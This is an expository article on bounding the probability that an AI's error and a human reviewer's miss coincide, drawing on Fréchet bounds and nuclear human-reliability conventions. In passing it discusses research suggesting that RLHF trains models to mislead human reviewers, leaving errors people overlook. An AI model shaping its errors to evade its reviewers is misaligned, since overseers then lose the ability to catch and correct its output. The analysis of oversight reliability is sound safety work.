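# Conservative Bounds on Combined Human and AI Failure When Their Dependence Is Unknown

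## Human review as a safeguard and the probability that both fail

Human review is a safeguard in which a person checks an artificial intelligence (AI) system's output before anyone acts on it. For example, a radiologist might check an AI's reading of a scan, or a programmer might read generated code before it goes live. Harm occurs only if the AI makes an error and the reviewer misses it, which should happen less often than an AI error alone. How much less often depends on whether the two failures tend to happen together, and in most applications nobody knows this. Safety engineers in nuclear power, chemical processing and other industries faced the same problem with their own safeguards decades ago and adopted fixed rules for it, many of them deliberately pessimistic.

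*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats oversight as a safety layer within a larger risk management system. In this framework, the effect of oversight depends on how detectable the errors are, how well the overseer can spot them, and what the overseer can then do. For example, an overseer with full power to reject bad output still can't stop an error that looks correct.

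### An AI drafts, an engineer reviews

Suppose an AI drafts changes to the software that controls a chemical plant. The software opens valves, runs pumps and shuts equipment down when the pressure gets too high. An engineer reads each change before release and can send it back. One dangerous error would be a misplaced condition that stops a shutdown from triggering.

Before relying on this arrangement, the plant's owner would want a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to cover single changes, because one can be enough to cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) gives two examples from conventional software. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012,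 an erroneous code deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, costing more than $460 million. Both changes passed through ordinary controls. The safety case under review rested on the premise that people working under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The external reviewers found no case studies or data supporting that premise, only an intuitive analogy.

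For the plant, the argument turns on a few probabilities. The *AI error rate*, p, is the probability that a drafted change contains a dangerous error before any review. The *measured miss rate*, q, comes from a test: someone plants errors in a batch of changes, independently of the AI, and counts the share that the engineer fails to catch. The *conditional miss probability*, c, is the probability that the engineer misses an error that the AI itself made. The probability that a change contains a dangerous error and the engineer also misses it, the *joint failure probability*, is then

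joint failure probability = p × c.

This holds however the two failures are related. But tests with planted errors measure q, and the formula requires c.

### Why the two rates are not enough

Suppose, for illustration, that p = 0.01 and q = 0.05. The usual shortcut is to use q in place of c and multiply it by p, which gives a *product estimate* of 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. By this estimate, the AI makes 100 dangerous errors in 10,000 changes, and five of them reach the plant.

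Multiplying the two rates gives the correct joint failure probability if the failures are independent, but the rates alone don't determine whether they are. Of the 10,000 changes, 100 contain an AI error, and there are 500 in which the engineer would miss an error if there were one. If the failures are independent, five changes fall in both groups. But all 100 changes with an AI error could be among the 500, in which case every dangerous error reaches the plant and the joint failure probability is 0.01, twenty times the product estimate. The groups could also have no changes in common, which would make the joint probability zero. *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004) explains that the dependence between two events is fully described by the size of their overlap, and that the separate probabilities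 only limit this size to a range, whose ends are the Fréchet bounds.

Ferson and colleagues call the belief that analysts may ignore dependence one of the "pernicious myths" of risk analysis. They add that analysts who know better sometimes ignore it anyway because they lack data. Independence is a convenient assumption in AI safety work too. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the sub-claims of a safety case as mutually independent when calculating confidence, though it acknowledges that common influences might link them.

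Even a careful test can give a value of q that is not close to c, because planted errors may differ from the AI's own. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through a set of AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. It is unknown how the planted errors compare with those in real papers, and the same problem arises when the reviewers are people. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting something from a paper. These systems would presumably have scored lower on a test set with more deletions.

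For software the mismatch may be systematic. According to *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, such code tends to fail quietly: it absorbs an error and keeps running in a degraded state, while the tests pass and the function returns a value. Human programmers do not produce this kind of fault at the same rate or in the same form, so ordinary code review is not especially suited to catching it. If the plant's test errors resemble human slips, q describes only how well the engineer catches those slips.

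Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how to measure c directly. The reviewer's miss rate is measured on the AI's own flawed outputs, which gives c, and separately on flaws from elsewhere, which gives q. He calls c/q the coincident-failure ratio. It equals 1 under independence and 20 in the worst case above. The procedure is sound but laborious. At p = 0.01, collecting 100 AI errors takes about 10,000 changes, and someone must find every error in them by a method better than the review under test. If the engineer had missed five of the 100, the 95 percent confidence interval for c would still run from under 2 to about 11 percent. Ghanem would also repeat the measurement at every change of model, which could mean several times a year at the present pace of releases.

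### How the failures become linked

Some changes are hard for both the AI and the engineer, say because they touch a tangle of old code that nobody fully understands. The AI's errors then pile up in exactly the places where the engineer's attention is least effective. Ghanem puts this in a formula, following a 1985 model by Eckhardt and Lee of programs that fail on the same inputs. Let b(x) be the probability that the AI errs on change x, and t(x) the probability that the engineer would miss an error there. If nothing else links the two, then

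joint failure probability = p × q + Cov(b, t),

where p and q are the averages of b and t over all changes. The last term, the covariance, is positive when b and t tend to be high on the same changes.

Suppose, for example, that one change in five is hard. The AI errs on 3 percent of the hard changes and 0.5 percent of the easy ones, and the engineer misses 15 percent of errors in hard changes and 2.5 percent in easy ones. The averages are again p = 0.01 and q = 0.05. Among 1,000 changes, the AI makes six errors in the 200 hard ones and four in the 800 easy ones. The engineer misses, on average, 0.9 of the six and 0.1 of the four, so one error in ten gets through. This gives c = 0.10 and a joint failure probability of 0.001, which is double the product estimate even though the AI has not influenced the engineer.

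People who work separately can still fail on the same cases. Ghanem describes Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The correlation may be weaker between people and AI models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, people and four AI models judged the same 999 images. Whether a person was right correlated only weakly with whether any given model was right (r = 0.26 to 0.34), compared with 0.66 to 0.84 between the models. Still, when error rates are low, even a modest correlation can make the probability that both fail several times the product of their individual error rates.

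Human and AI failures also become dependent when the reviewer sees the AI's answer first and is swayed by it. This is hard to avoid in software review because the draft being reviewed is the AI's answer, but the engineer could at least write down what the change should do before opening it.

The AI and the human reviewer may also rely on the same faulty source. If the plant's specification gives the wrong pressure limit, the AI will code that limit, and an engineer who checks the code against the specification will find that they match.

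The remaining link comes from training. Developers commonly train AI models by rewarding outputs that people rate highly, which removes the errors people notice and leaves those they overlook. Suppose a model starts out making 1,000 errors, of which reviewers would miss 50, and training removes nine-tenths of the noticeable ones. The model now makes 95 noticeable errors and the same 50 that reviewers miss. Its error rate has fallen almost sevenfold, while c has risen from 0.05 to 0.34. Reviewers still miss 50 errors, but multiplying the new p by the old q would wrongly show an almost sevenfold drop in combined failures.

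Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) make this argument about AI systems that carry out safety research in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They expect the surviving errors to concentrate among those human reviewers are least likely to catch. Direct evidence is limited. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that, after RLHF, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on a reading task and 18 on a programming task. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that, on the reading task, the model had mostly trained on passages cut too short to contain the answer, and the automatic judge that rewarded it had not seen the passage. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, training made the answers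 more accurate in the one setting they re-ran. They did not repeat the human part of the study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The mechanism is therefore credible, but the size of its effect in ordinary training is unknown.

Dependence can also make joint failure less likely. The planted errors in the test were subtle, but an AI may make errors that a person spots at once, such as a call to a function that does not exist. Then c is smaller than q, and the product estimate is too high. With c = 0.01, the joint failure probability would be 0.0001, a fifth of the product estimate. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many errors in current AI research output are relatively easy to catch, though they expect this to change as the tasks become harder to verify. They also warn that reviewers may find it difficult to recognise mistakes unlike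 human ones. Unfamiliar errors therefore seem capable of being either easier or harder to catch, and reasoning alone cannot settle which effect dominates for control software.

### Bounds, estimates and conventions

An analyst who does not know c can replace it with an estimate or a conservative bound. An *estimate* is meant to be close to the true value but may be too high or too low. A *conservative bound* is a value that c cannot exceed as long as the stated assumptions hold.

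Many numbers that engineers call conservative fall between the two. *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, distinguishes conservative from bounding analyses using the *human error probability*, the probability that a person fails at a defined task when called on to do it. According to the glossary, the analyst sets this probability to a value that is unlikely to be exceeded in a conservative analysis, and to 1.0 in a bounding analysis. For the plant, setting c = 0.3 because no trial of the engineer has come out that badly is conservative, but the value might still be too low, whereas c = 1 cannot be.

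A *convention* is a number or rule that a profession has agreed to apply to a type of case instead of analysing each case separately. Its authority comes from a standard, a handbook or a regulator. Some conventions are true bounds, but others are rounded judgements that have worked well enough, and a figure that is cautious in one industry may not be cautious in another.

Several conservative methods could be applied to human review of AI output. The worst-case bound, or Fréchet bound, is the largest joint probability of failure consistent with the separate probabilities. Nuclear analysts sometimes assume complete dependence between linked operator errors, which means that the second failure is certain once the first has happened. They also use a minimum joint probability, the lowest value an analyst may assign to the chance that several human actions all fail. In process plants, a credit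 limit caps the risk reduction that anyone may claim for an operator's response to an alarm. For redundant equipment, a minimum beta factor sets the smallest share of a component's failures that an analyst may attribute to causes that also disable its partner.

Each convention can be judged by its *pessimism*, the ratio of the joint failure probability it states to the true one. Since the true probability is unknown, this ratio has to be calculated for a range of values of c. Stating 0.01 for the plant is pessimistic by a factor of 10 if c is 0.10, by a factor of 2 if c is 0.5, and not at all if c is 1. The product estimate is optimistic if c is 0.10, because it is half the true probability. Excess pessimism also has a drawback. Fixing c at 1 gives the engineer's review no credit, so the safety case would be the same if the plant stopped doing the review.

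The pessimism also needs a justification. A bound requires only its assumptions and some arithmetic, but a figure for operators answering alarms depends on what people have learned about operators and alarms. An engineer reading the fortieth AI-drafted change of the day is doing a different job, so anyone who borrows the figure should explain why it applies there.

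## The worst-case bound when dependence is unknown, and how partial knowledge narrows it

The worst-case bound comes from asking how far two events can overlap when the analyst knows only how probable each one is.

### How far two events can overlap

Ferson and colleagues draw the two events as shapes inside a square of area 1. The area of each shape equals the probability of its event, and the area of their overlap equals the joint probability, whatever the shapes' outlines. In their example, the shapes have areas of 0.29 and 0.22. If the events are independent, the overlap is 0.29 × 0.22 = 0.0638. The overlap is largest, at 0.22, when the smaller shape lies entirely inside the larger one, and it is zero when the shapes do not touch. If the dependence is unknown, the joint probability therefore lies between 0 and 0.22.

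Two large shapes cannot avoid each other. With areas of 0.6 and 0.7 they would need 1.3 units of space in a square that has only 1, so at least 0.3 must overlap. Together, the two limits are the Fréchet bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper limit also follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A). Swapping the events shows that it cannot exceed P(B). George Boole knew at least the limits for joint events in 1854. In 1935 Maurice Fréchet proved that they hold for every form of dependence and that nobody can tighten them without information about the dependence.

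For the chemical plant, the formula gives the same range of 0 to 0.01 as counting the changes did. The true value could be 0.01, and no calculation from the same two numbers can rule that out, so an analyst who wants a lower figure needs more information about the plant.

The bound is also only as accurate as the estimate of p. If an audit finds 10 dangerous errors in 1,000 changes, the estimate is 0.01, but a cautious analyst would use the upper 95 percent confidence limit, which is about 0.017. The problem is bigger if the auditors have the same blind spots as the engineer. If they overlook half of the AI's errors, they will report p = 0.01 when the true value is 0.02, and the supposed worst case will be too low by a factor of two.

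With more than two safeguards, the upper bound is the smallest of the safeguards' failure probabilities. Ferson and colleagues give an example with three events of probability 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, whose joint probability can be anything from 0 to 0.001. If the plant hires two more engineers, each of whom also misses 5 percent of errors, multiplying the rates gives 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or one change in 800,000. The worst-case bound is still 0.01, because all three engineers might overlook the same errors. An extra layer lowers the bound only if it fails less often than the best existing layer. A plant that relied on the bound alone would have no numerical reason to add a second reviewer, although a second reviewer would almost certainly catch something.

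Measuring how often each pair of safeguards fails together is not enough to determine how often they all do. Li (2026) constructs two cases in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* in which three steps each fail half the time and every pair fails together 27 percent of the time. All three fail together in 4 percent of runs in one case and 27 percent in the other. An owner who wants credit for two reviewers therefore needs data on how often the AI and both reviewers all fail together.

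### When the reviewer's miss rate belongs in the bound

At the plant, p is the smaller rate, so q does not affect the bound. It would if the reviewer were more reliable than the AI. Suppose the plant gives the AI a harder job, on which p = 0.2, while q stays at 0.05. The formula min(p, q) then gives 0.05, a quarter of the AI error rate. In most cases there is no basis for crediting the review with this reduction, even though the formula appears to need no assumption about dependence.

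The Fréchet bounds apply to two events defined on the same change: the AI makes an error in it, and the engineer would miss an error of the kind the AI makes there. The measured miss rate, q, is the probability of the second event only if the testers planted errors of that kind, spread them over a representative set of changes, and had the engineer work under normal conditions. If they planted ordinary typing slips instead, q is the probability that the engineer would miss a typing slip.

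Suppose the AI gets 200 of 1,000 changes wrong. All 200 errors are silent failures, in which the code suppresses a fault and keeps running. The engineer misses 60 percent of them, so 120 dangerous changes reach the plant, although the min(p, q) bound is 50. This is consistent with the measured miss rate of 0.05, because the test contained no silent failures. When the planted errors differ in kind from the AI's own, the only remaining bound is p, the AI's error rate.

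Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio, c/q, can sometimes reveal the mismatch afterwards. If q describes the right errors, the joint failure probability p × c cannot exceed q, so c/q cannot exceed 1/p, which is 5 in this example. Here the ratio is 0.6/0.05 = 12, so the planted errors were the wrong kind. A ratio below 5 would not show whether they were the right kind.

Nuclear analysts who assume complete dependence between operator errors set c = 1, which also gives p. This result equals the Fréchet maximum when p is smaller than q and exceeds it when p is larger. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, raise the excess as an objection to THERP, the nuclear industry's handbook method for estimating human error. In their example, P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.04, so complete dependence gives a joint probability of 0.7. But the joint probability cannot exceed P(B), so the probability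 of B given A can be at most 0.04/0.7, or about 0.057.

The arithmetic is right if 0.04 is the probability of B over all occasions. But analysts who set c = 1 may be assuming that the first failure changes the conditions for the second task, so that a figure measured under ordinary conditions no longer applies. Human review of AI output raises the same issue. If p = 0.2 and the miss rate of 0.05 was measured on typing slips, 0.05 is too low a bound, however rigorous it looks. The correct bound is 0.2, which seems impossible only because it exceeds the measured miss rate.

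### When dependence makes a system safer

Dependence raises the probability that both safeguards fail, but it lowers the probability that at least one does. Which probability matters depends on how the system works. Li studied AI agents that handle network intrusions in two steps, first identifying the type of traffic and then the exact variant of an attack. The result is wrong if either step is wrong. Across six open models and two datasets, the average correlation between errors at the two steps was 0.298. Li then calculated how this correlation would affect two steps that each fail 5 percent of the time. The table adds the two extremes given by the Fréchet bounds.

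| Relation between the two failures | Both fail | Either fails |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same case | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.0025 | 0.0975 |
| Correlation of 0.298 | 0.0167 | 0.0833 |
| Always on the same case | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The probability that at least one of the human and the AI fails is the sum of their error rates minus the probability that both fail. If their errors fall on the same cases, more cases have no errors.

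Complete dependence is the most pessimistic assumption when a reviewer checks an AI, but the most optimistic one when every step in a chain has to be right. Suppose the AI diagnoses a fault from the plant's sensor logs and the engineer designs a repair based on the diagnosis without checking it. The repair fails if either of them errs. Assuming complete dependence (c = 1) would give a failure probability of 0.05, when the true figure could be as high as 0.10. The conservative assumption can change within one safety case, so a rule such as "assume complete dependence" needs to come with a definition of failure.

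### Knowing the direction or the correlation

An analyst who cannot measure the dependence might still be confident of its direction. Ferson and colleagues show that if two failures can only be positively dependent, meaning that they coincide at least as often as independent failures would, the joint probability lies between the product of the two rates and the smaller rate. For the plant, this range is 0.0005 to 0.01. Knowing the direction raises the lower limit but does not change the upper limit, which is the one a safety case needs.

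If the failures can only be negatively dependent, the probability of joint failure ranges from the Fréchet minimum to the product, so the product estimate becomes a conservative bound. Ferson and colleagues describe a pair of redundant safety systems in which one always responds first to a certain kind of event. If use wears a system out, the one that responds less often stays in better condition, and the two might fail together less often than they would if they were independent. A similar argument is hard to make for human review, because most of the links described earlier make joint failure more likely. An owner who believed that the AI's errors were unusually obvious would need to provide evidence.

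A correlation coefficient contains more information than a direction. For two events with probabilities a and b and correlation r, the joint probability is

P(A and B) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) b(1 − b)).

In the example with probabilities of 0.29 and 0.22, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint probability from 0.0638 to 0.101. Ferson and colleagues calculate that the correlation can only lie between −0.339 and 0.831 for these two probabilities, and that putting r = −1 into the formula gives a negative probability.

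For rare failures the possible range is much narrower, which makes correlations easy to misread. At the plant, r can only lie between about −0.02 and 0.44, and it reaches 0.44 only under complete dependence. A correlation of 0.023 is enough to double the product estimate, as in the example with hard and easy changes. A correlation of 0.1, which many researchers would call negligible, multiplies it by more than five. The study of synthetic legal evidence found correlations of roughly 0.3 between people and AI models. There is no particular reason to expect the same figure in software review, but at the plant it would make c about 0.70.

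Correlation between events can also be defined in more than one way. Ferson and colleagues describe an alternative definition, the Frank model, in which a correlation of 0.2 gives a joint probability of 0.0695 instead of 0.101. A safety case that cites a correlation should therefore also give the joint probability it implies. Li likewise recommends basing any certificate on the measured overlap and using the correlation only as a description. If the joint failure probability is 0.001, an auditor measuring the overlap has to examine about 3,000 changes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing even one joint failure.

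### Difficulty as a source of dependence

The covariance formula used earlier for the plant, p × q + Cov(b, t), has its origin in work on redundant software. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, considered several programs that different people write to do the same job. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written for the job fails on input x. If two programs come from the same development process, θ is the same function for both, and the covariance becomes a variance:

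P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + Var(θ).

A variance cannot be negative, so separately written programs fail together at least as often as independence predicts. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard. The same holds for two engineers who, as in the earlier example, each miss 15 percent of errors in the hard fifth of the changes and 2.5 percent in the rest. Each misses 5 percent on average, so the probability that both miss an error would be 0.05² = 0.0025 under independence. With these miss rates it is 0.2 × 0.15² + 0.8 × 0.025² = 0.005, twice as high.

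Li found a similar pattern in the intrusion-handling agents. Using different models for the two steps produced about as much dependence as using one model for both, which suggests that the dependence came from hard cases rather than from the peculiarities of a particular model.

A person and an AI come from different development processes, so they may find different cases difficult. In *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989), Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. The extra term is then a covariance, which can be negative, in which case the pair fails together less often than it would if the failures were independent.

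This could happen at the plant if the engineer knows that the tangled code is difficult and gives it extra time. Suppose she misses only 2 percent of errors there but 5.75 percent in the easy changes, so her average is still 0.05. The AI errs on 3 percent of the hard changes and 0.5 percent of the easy ones, as before. The joint failure probability is now 0.2 × 0.03 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.005 × 0.0575 = 0.00035, which is 30 percent less than the product estimate. Managers could encourage this by directing the engineer's time towards the changes where the AI does worst. But *Bounds on the Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software Built by Forcing Diversity* notes that Littlewood and Miller's theorems on better-than-independent performance concerned very special scenarios. An owner cannot claim negative covariance only because the second reviewer is of a different kind.

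*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, by Knight and Leveson, reports the classic test of these ideas. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work, wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Every program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. The programs were good; six never failed, and the worst failed on slightly less than 1 percent of the cases.

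Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. The reported test statistic implies that independence would have produced about 126, roughly a tenth as many. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Some of the shared mistakes came from misconceptions that the students had arrived at separately. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding.

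The published counts also give c for these programs. When one program failed, another picked at random failed with it about 1.8 percent of the time, compared with an average failure rate of about 0.07 percent. For an average pair, assuming independence would have badly understated the joint failures, and setting c = 1 would have overstated them by a factor of about 54.

Neither ratio can be assumed to apply to human review. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other applications. The programs had at most about a thousand lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. The programs also ran in parallel, whereas an engineer reads the AI's draft and may be persuaded by it. Ghanem cites two 2026 repetitions of the experiment with coding agents, and both found substantial common failure. Knight and Leveson's experiment does show that a second safeguard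 can be very useful even when dependence is strong in relative terms.

### Bounds by class of error

The most useful partial knowledge is an upper limit on c for some of the AI's errors. Suppose the plant's analysts divide the AI's dangerous errors into two classes. Errors with a total probability of 0.008 belong to a class that the engineer is known to catch reliably, such as wrong units in a calculation, and for which c is at most 0.02. The remaining 0.002 covers everything else. Nothing is known about how well the engineer catches those errors, so the analysts set c = 1 for them. The bound is

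0.008 × 0.02 + 0.002 × 1 = 0.00216.

This is less than a quarter of the plain bound of 0.01, and it does not assume independence anywhere. The bound is lower because the analysts are now ignorant about only a fifth of the errors instead of all of them.

More than 90 percent of the new bound comes from the unknown class. If more tests halved the limit for the known class, from 0.02 to 0.01, the bound would fall only to 0.00208. Moving half of the unknown errors into the known class would lower it to 0.00118. Analysts would therefore do better to study the unknown errors than to test the engineer again on the known ones.

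The analysts must define the classes in advance, so that they can assign an error to a class without knowing whether the engineer caught it. Otherwise the known class could end up consisting of the errors the engineer caught. The analysts also need upper limits for the AI's error rate in each class, and these can shift when the model changes. If a new model has the same total error rate but splits it evenly between the two classes, the bound rises to 0.0051. To show with 95 percent confidence that c is no higher than 0.02, the engineer would have to catch 149 out of 149 errors in the known class. At a rate of 0.008, the AI would make that many in about 18,600 changes. Replanting errors from the AI's earlier drafts would be quicker, provided that the copies are as hard to spot as new errors.

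Reactor engineers have used classes slightly differently. *A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) analyses a nuclear protection system with two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. One channel is hardware only, and the other also contains software. The engineers sort the possible emergencies into classes by the equipment each requires. They can estimate how often the hardware fails in each class, but for the software they have only an average over all emergencies.

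The method assumes that the software fails where it would do the most damage. The analyst starts with the class in which the hardware-only channel is weakest and assigns software failures to it until the other channel is certain to fail there. The analyst then moves to the class where the hardware-only channel is next weakest, and so on until the assigned failures account for the software's average failure probability. In an artificial example with six classes and an average software failure probability of 0.001, this gives a system failure probability of 7.32 in a million. Spreading the software failures evenly would give 0.68 in a million, which is too optimistic by a factor of almost 11 if the worst case is true. The plain Fréchet maximum for the same system is about 466 in a million, so knowing how one channel's failures vary lowers the bound by a factor of more than 60. The improvement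 is so large because the hardware-only channel is reliable even in its worst class, where it fails less than 1 percent of the time.

We can apply the same procedure to the plant's hard and easy changes. Suppose tests have shown that the engineer misses 15 percent of errors in the hard changes and 2.5 percent in the easy ones, but nobody knows where the AI's errors fall. In the worst case, all of the AI's errors fall in the hard changes, which gives 0.01 × 0.15 = 0.0015. This is higher than the 0.001 of the original example, as a worst case should be, but far lower than 0.01.

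This calculation makes the strong assumption that the two channels fail independently within each class. Bishop and colleagues justify this for the reactor on the grounds that the channels are physically isolated and the hardware fails equally often on all emergencies in a class. They say that a more conservative method is needed if the hardware-only channel's failure probability might vary within a class. An engineer's failure probability almost certainly does vary, because some hard changes are harder than others, and the AI's errors may be concentrated in the harder ones. The figure of 0.0015 is therefore a true bound only if the engineer misses at most 15 percent of the AI's errors in hard changes and at most 15 percent in easy ones. The earlier figure of 0.00216 does not have this weakness, because it starts from a limit on c itself.

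### A second channel that might be perfect

In one case, multiplying two probabilities gives a conservative bound even though the failures may be dependent. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this result from work on the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The primary system was required to fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. It ran on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contained no faults. The secondary system was hard-wired and so much simpler that engineers could at least consider claiming that its design had no faults.

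Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if it will never fail, however long it operates. The two channels can fail together only if A fails and B is imperfect, so

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1 percent chance that B contains a fault, the bound is one in 100,000. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether B contains a fault does not depend on the demand, even though a difficult demand may make A more likely to fail. The calculation also assumes, conservatively, that a faulty B fails every time A does. The assessors' uncertainty about the two probabilities may still be linked, so Littlewood and Rushby add a further step and a third parameter to account for this.

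An engineer who reviews code is a poor candidate for channel B, because she would have to never miss a dangerous error, however many changes she reads. Her measured miss rate of 0.05 rules this out, so the probability that she is not perfect is 1 and the bound returns to p. Even if she had missed nothing in the test, that would not help much, since perfection here is a fixed property and her attention varies from day to day. The evidence Littlewood and Rushby have in mind includes a formal specification and a mathematical proof that the software meets it, neither of which exists for a person. In *Modeling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues likewise limit the product bound to special cases in which the second channel is simple enough to be possibly perfect.

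A small automatic checker would fit the argument better. It might only reject changes that alter the pressure at which the plant shuts down. Suppose it covers half of the plant's unknown class, the errors in that half have a total probability of 0.001, and assessors estimate a 1 percent chance that the checker is faulty. Those errors then contribute at most 0.00001 to the joint failure probability, and the bound for the plant falls from 0.00216 to 0.00117. The checker accounts for all of that improvement, and the engineer still gets credit only for the class of errors she has been shown to catch.

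## Nuclear plants: assumed dependence between operator errors and a minimum joint probability

The reactor protection systems described so far act automatically. In many accidents the operators also have to act, often several times, and one crew may fail at more than one of its tasks. Nuclear analysts include these failures in a *probabilistic risk assessment*, a model that lists the ways an accident could happen and calculates how often each should occur. Accidents are too rare for anyone to count how often operators fail in them, so analysts estimate each human error probability from simulator exercises, general models of human performance and expert judgement. They then have to decide how the failures are related, usually with even less data.

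### Several operator failures in one accident

Suppose a reactor loses the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. The operators can start the auxiliary feedwater pumps or get the main pumps running again. If neither works, they can cool the core by "feed and bleed", pumping cold water into the reactor's cooling circuit and letting hot water out through a valve. In one sequence in the model, the operators fail at all three, and the analyst needs a probability for that sequence.

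*Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), a guide from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), gives an example of a longer chain from one utility's model. The operators fail to control the water level with the high-pressure pumps, fail to lower the pressure so that other pumps can take over, fail to restore cooling to a room full of switchgear, and fail to connect a portable generator. These actions are due between ten minutes and six hours after the accident begins.

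If each of the four operator actions failed once in 100 attempts and the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million times. That rate seems too low to be believable for a single crew working from the same instruments and the same idea of what has gone wrong. Wrongly assuming independence would also be hard to notice, because the software drops combinations of events whose frequency is below a cut-off. Presley, Parry and colleagues (2016) point out in *Use of Minimum Bounds for Joint Human Error Probabilities in PRA* that a sequence with an implausibly low joint probability can therefore vanish from the results before a reviewer sees it.

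Human review of AI output has the same form, with the AI's error as the first failure and the reviewer's failure to catch it as the second. But nuclear analysts developed their conventions for people, so applying them to an AI and a reviewer extends them beyond their original use.

### The five levels of dependence

Most analysts start from THERP, the method in Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, published in final form in 1983. THERP has five levels of dependence between one task and the next, each with a formula for c, the probability that the second task fails given that the first has failed. In the table, q is the probability that the second task fails when nothing links it to the first. The last two columns use a failure probability of 1 in 100 for each task on its own.

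| Level of dependence | Formula for c | Weight a | c | Both tasks fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | q | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19q)/20 | 1/20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6q)/7 | 1/7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + q)/2 | 1/2 | 0.505 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write all five formulas as one:

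c = a + (1 − a)q.

The weight a is the *degree of dependence*. One way to read it is as the share of first failures that make the second failure certain. After the other first failures, the second task fails at its usual rate.

When q is small, c is close to a. Suppose better training cuts q, the failure probability of the second task, from 0.01 to 0.001. At low dependence, c falls only from 0.06 to 0.051. The analyst's choice of level therefore affects c far more than the estimate of q does, and training cannot bring c below 0.05 unless the analyst also changes the level.

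The scale can also describe the earlier examples. In the chemical plant with hard and easy changes, q was 0.05 and c was 0.10, so a is 0.053, almost exactly low dependence. For an average pair of programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, a is about 0.017, well below the low level. A correlation of about 0.3 at the plant, like the one between people and AI models in the study of synthetic legal evidence, would make a about 0.68, between high and complete. The scale can't represent an engineer who does better than usual on the AI's errors, because c can't be less than q. Assuming complete dependence can also give a joint probability above the Fréchet maximum, as Herberger and Boring objected.

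Analysts choose a level by looking at what the two actions have in common. In EPRI's software, which is widely used in the United States, they follow a decision tree based on whether the same crew performs both actions, whether the actions share cues, whether they are needed at about the same time and in the same place, whether there are enough people for both, and how much stress the crew is under.

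For longer chains, analysts usually apply the formulas one pair at a time. Three actions that each fail once in 100 attempts, with low dependence between neighbours, give a joint failure probability of 0.01 × 0.0595 × 0.0595, or about 0.000035. This assumes that the third action depends only on the second, which would be false if a misunderstanding lasted through the whole accident.

### Who has to justify what

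Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026), in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology*, describe the traditional practice. Analysts search the model's results for combinations of human failures and assume complete dependence within each combination unless they can justify a lower level. For three actions that each have a failure probability of 0.01, complete dependence gives a joint probability of 0.01, while independence gives one in a million.

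According to Thornsbury and colleagues, the search turns up thousands to tens of thousands of combinations, all of which need evaluating, and the results are often conservative and teach analysts little for the effort. A single AI and a single reviewer form only one combination, so applying the same rule to them would take much less work. The owner of the chemical plant would set c = 1 and need evidence to use a lower value.

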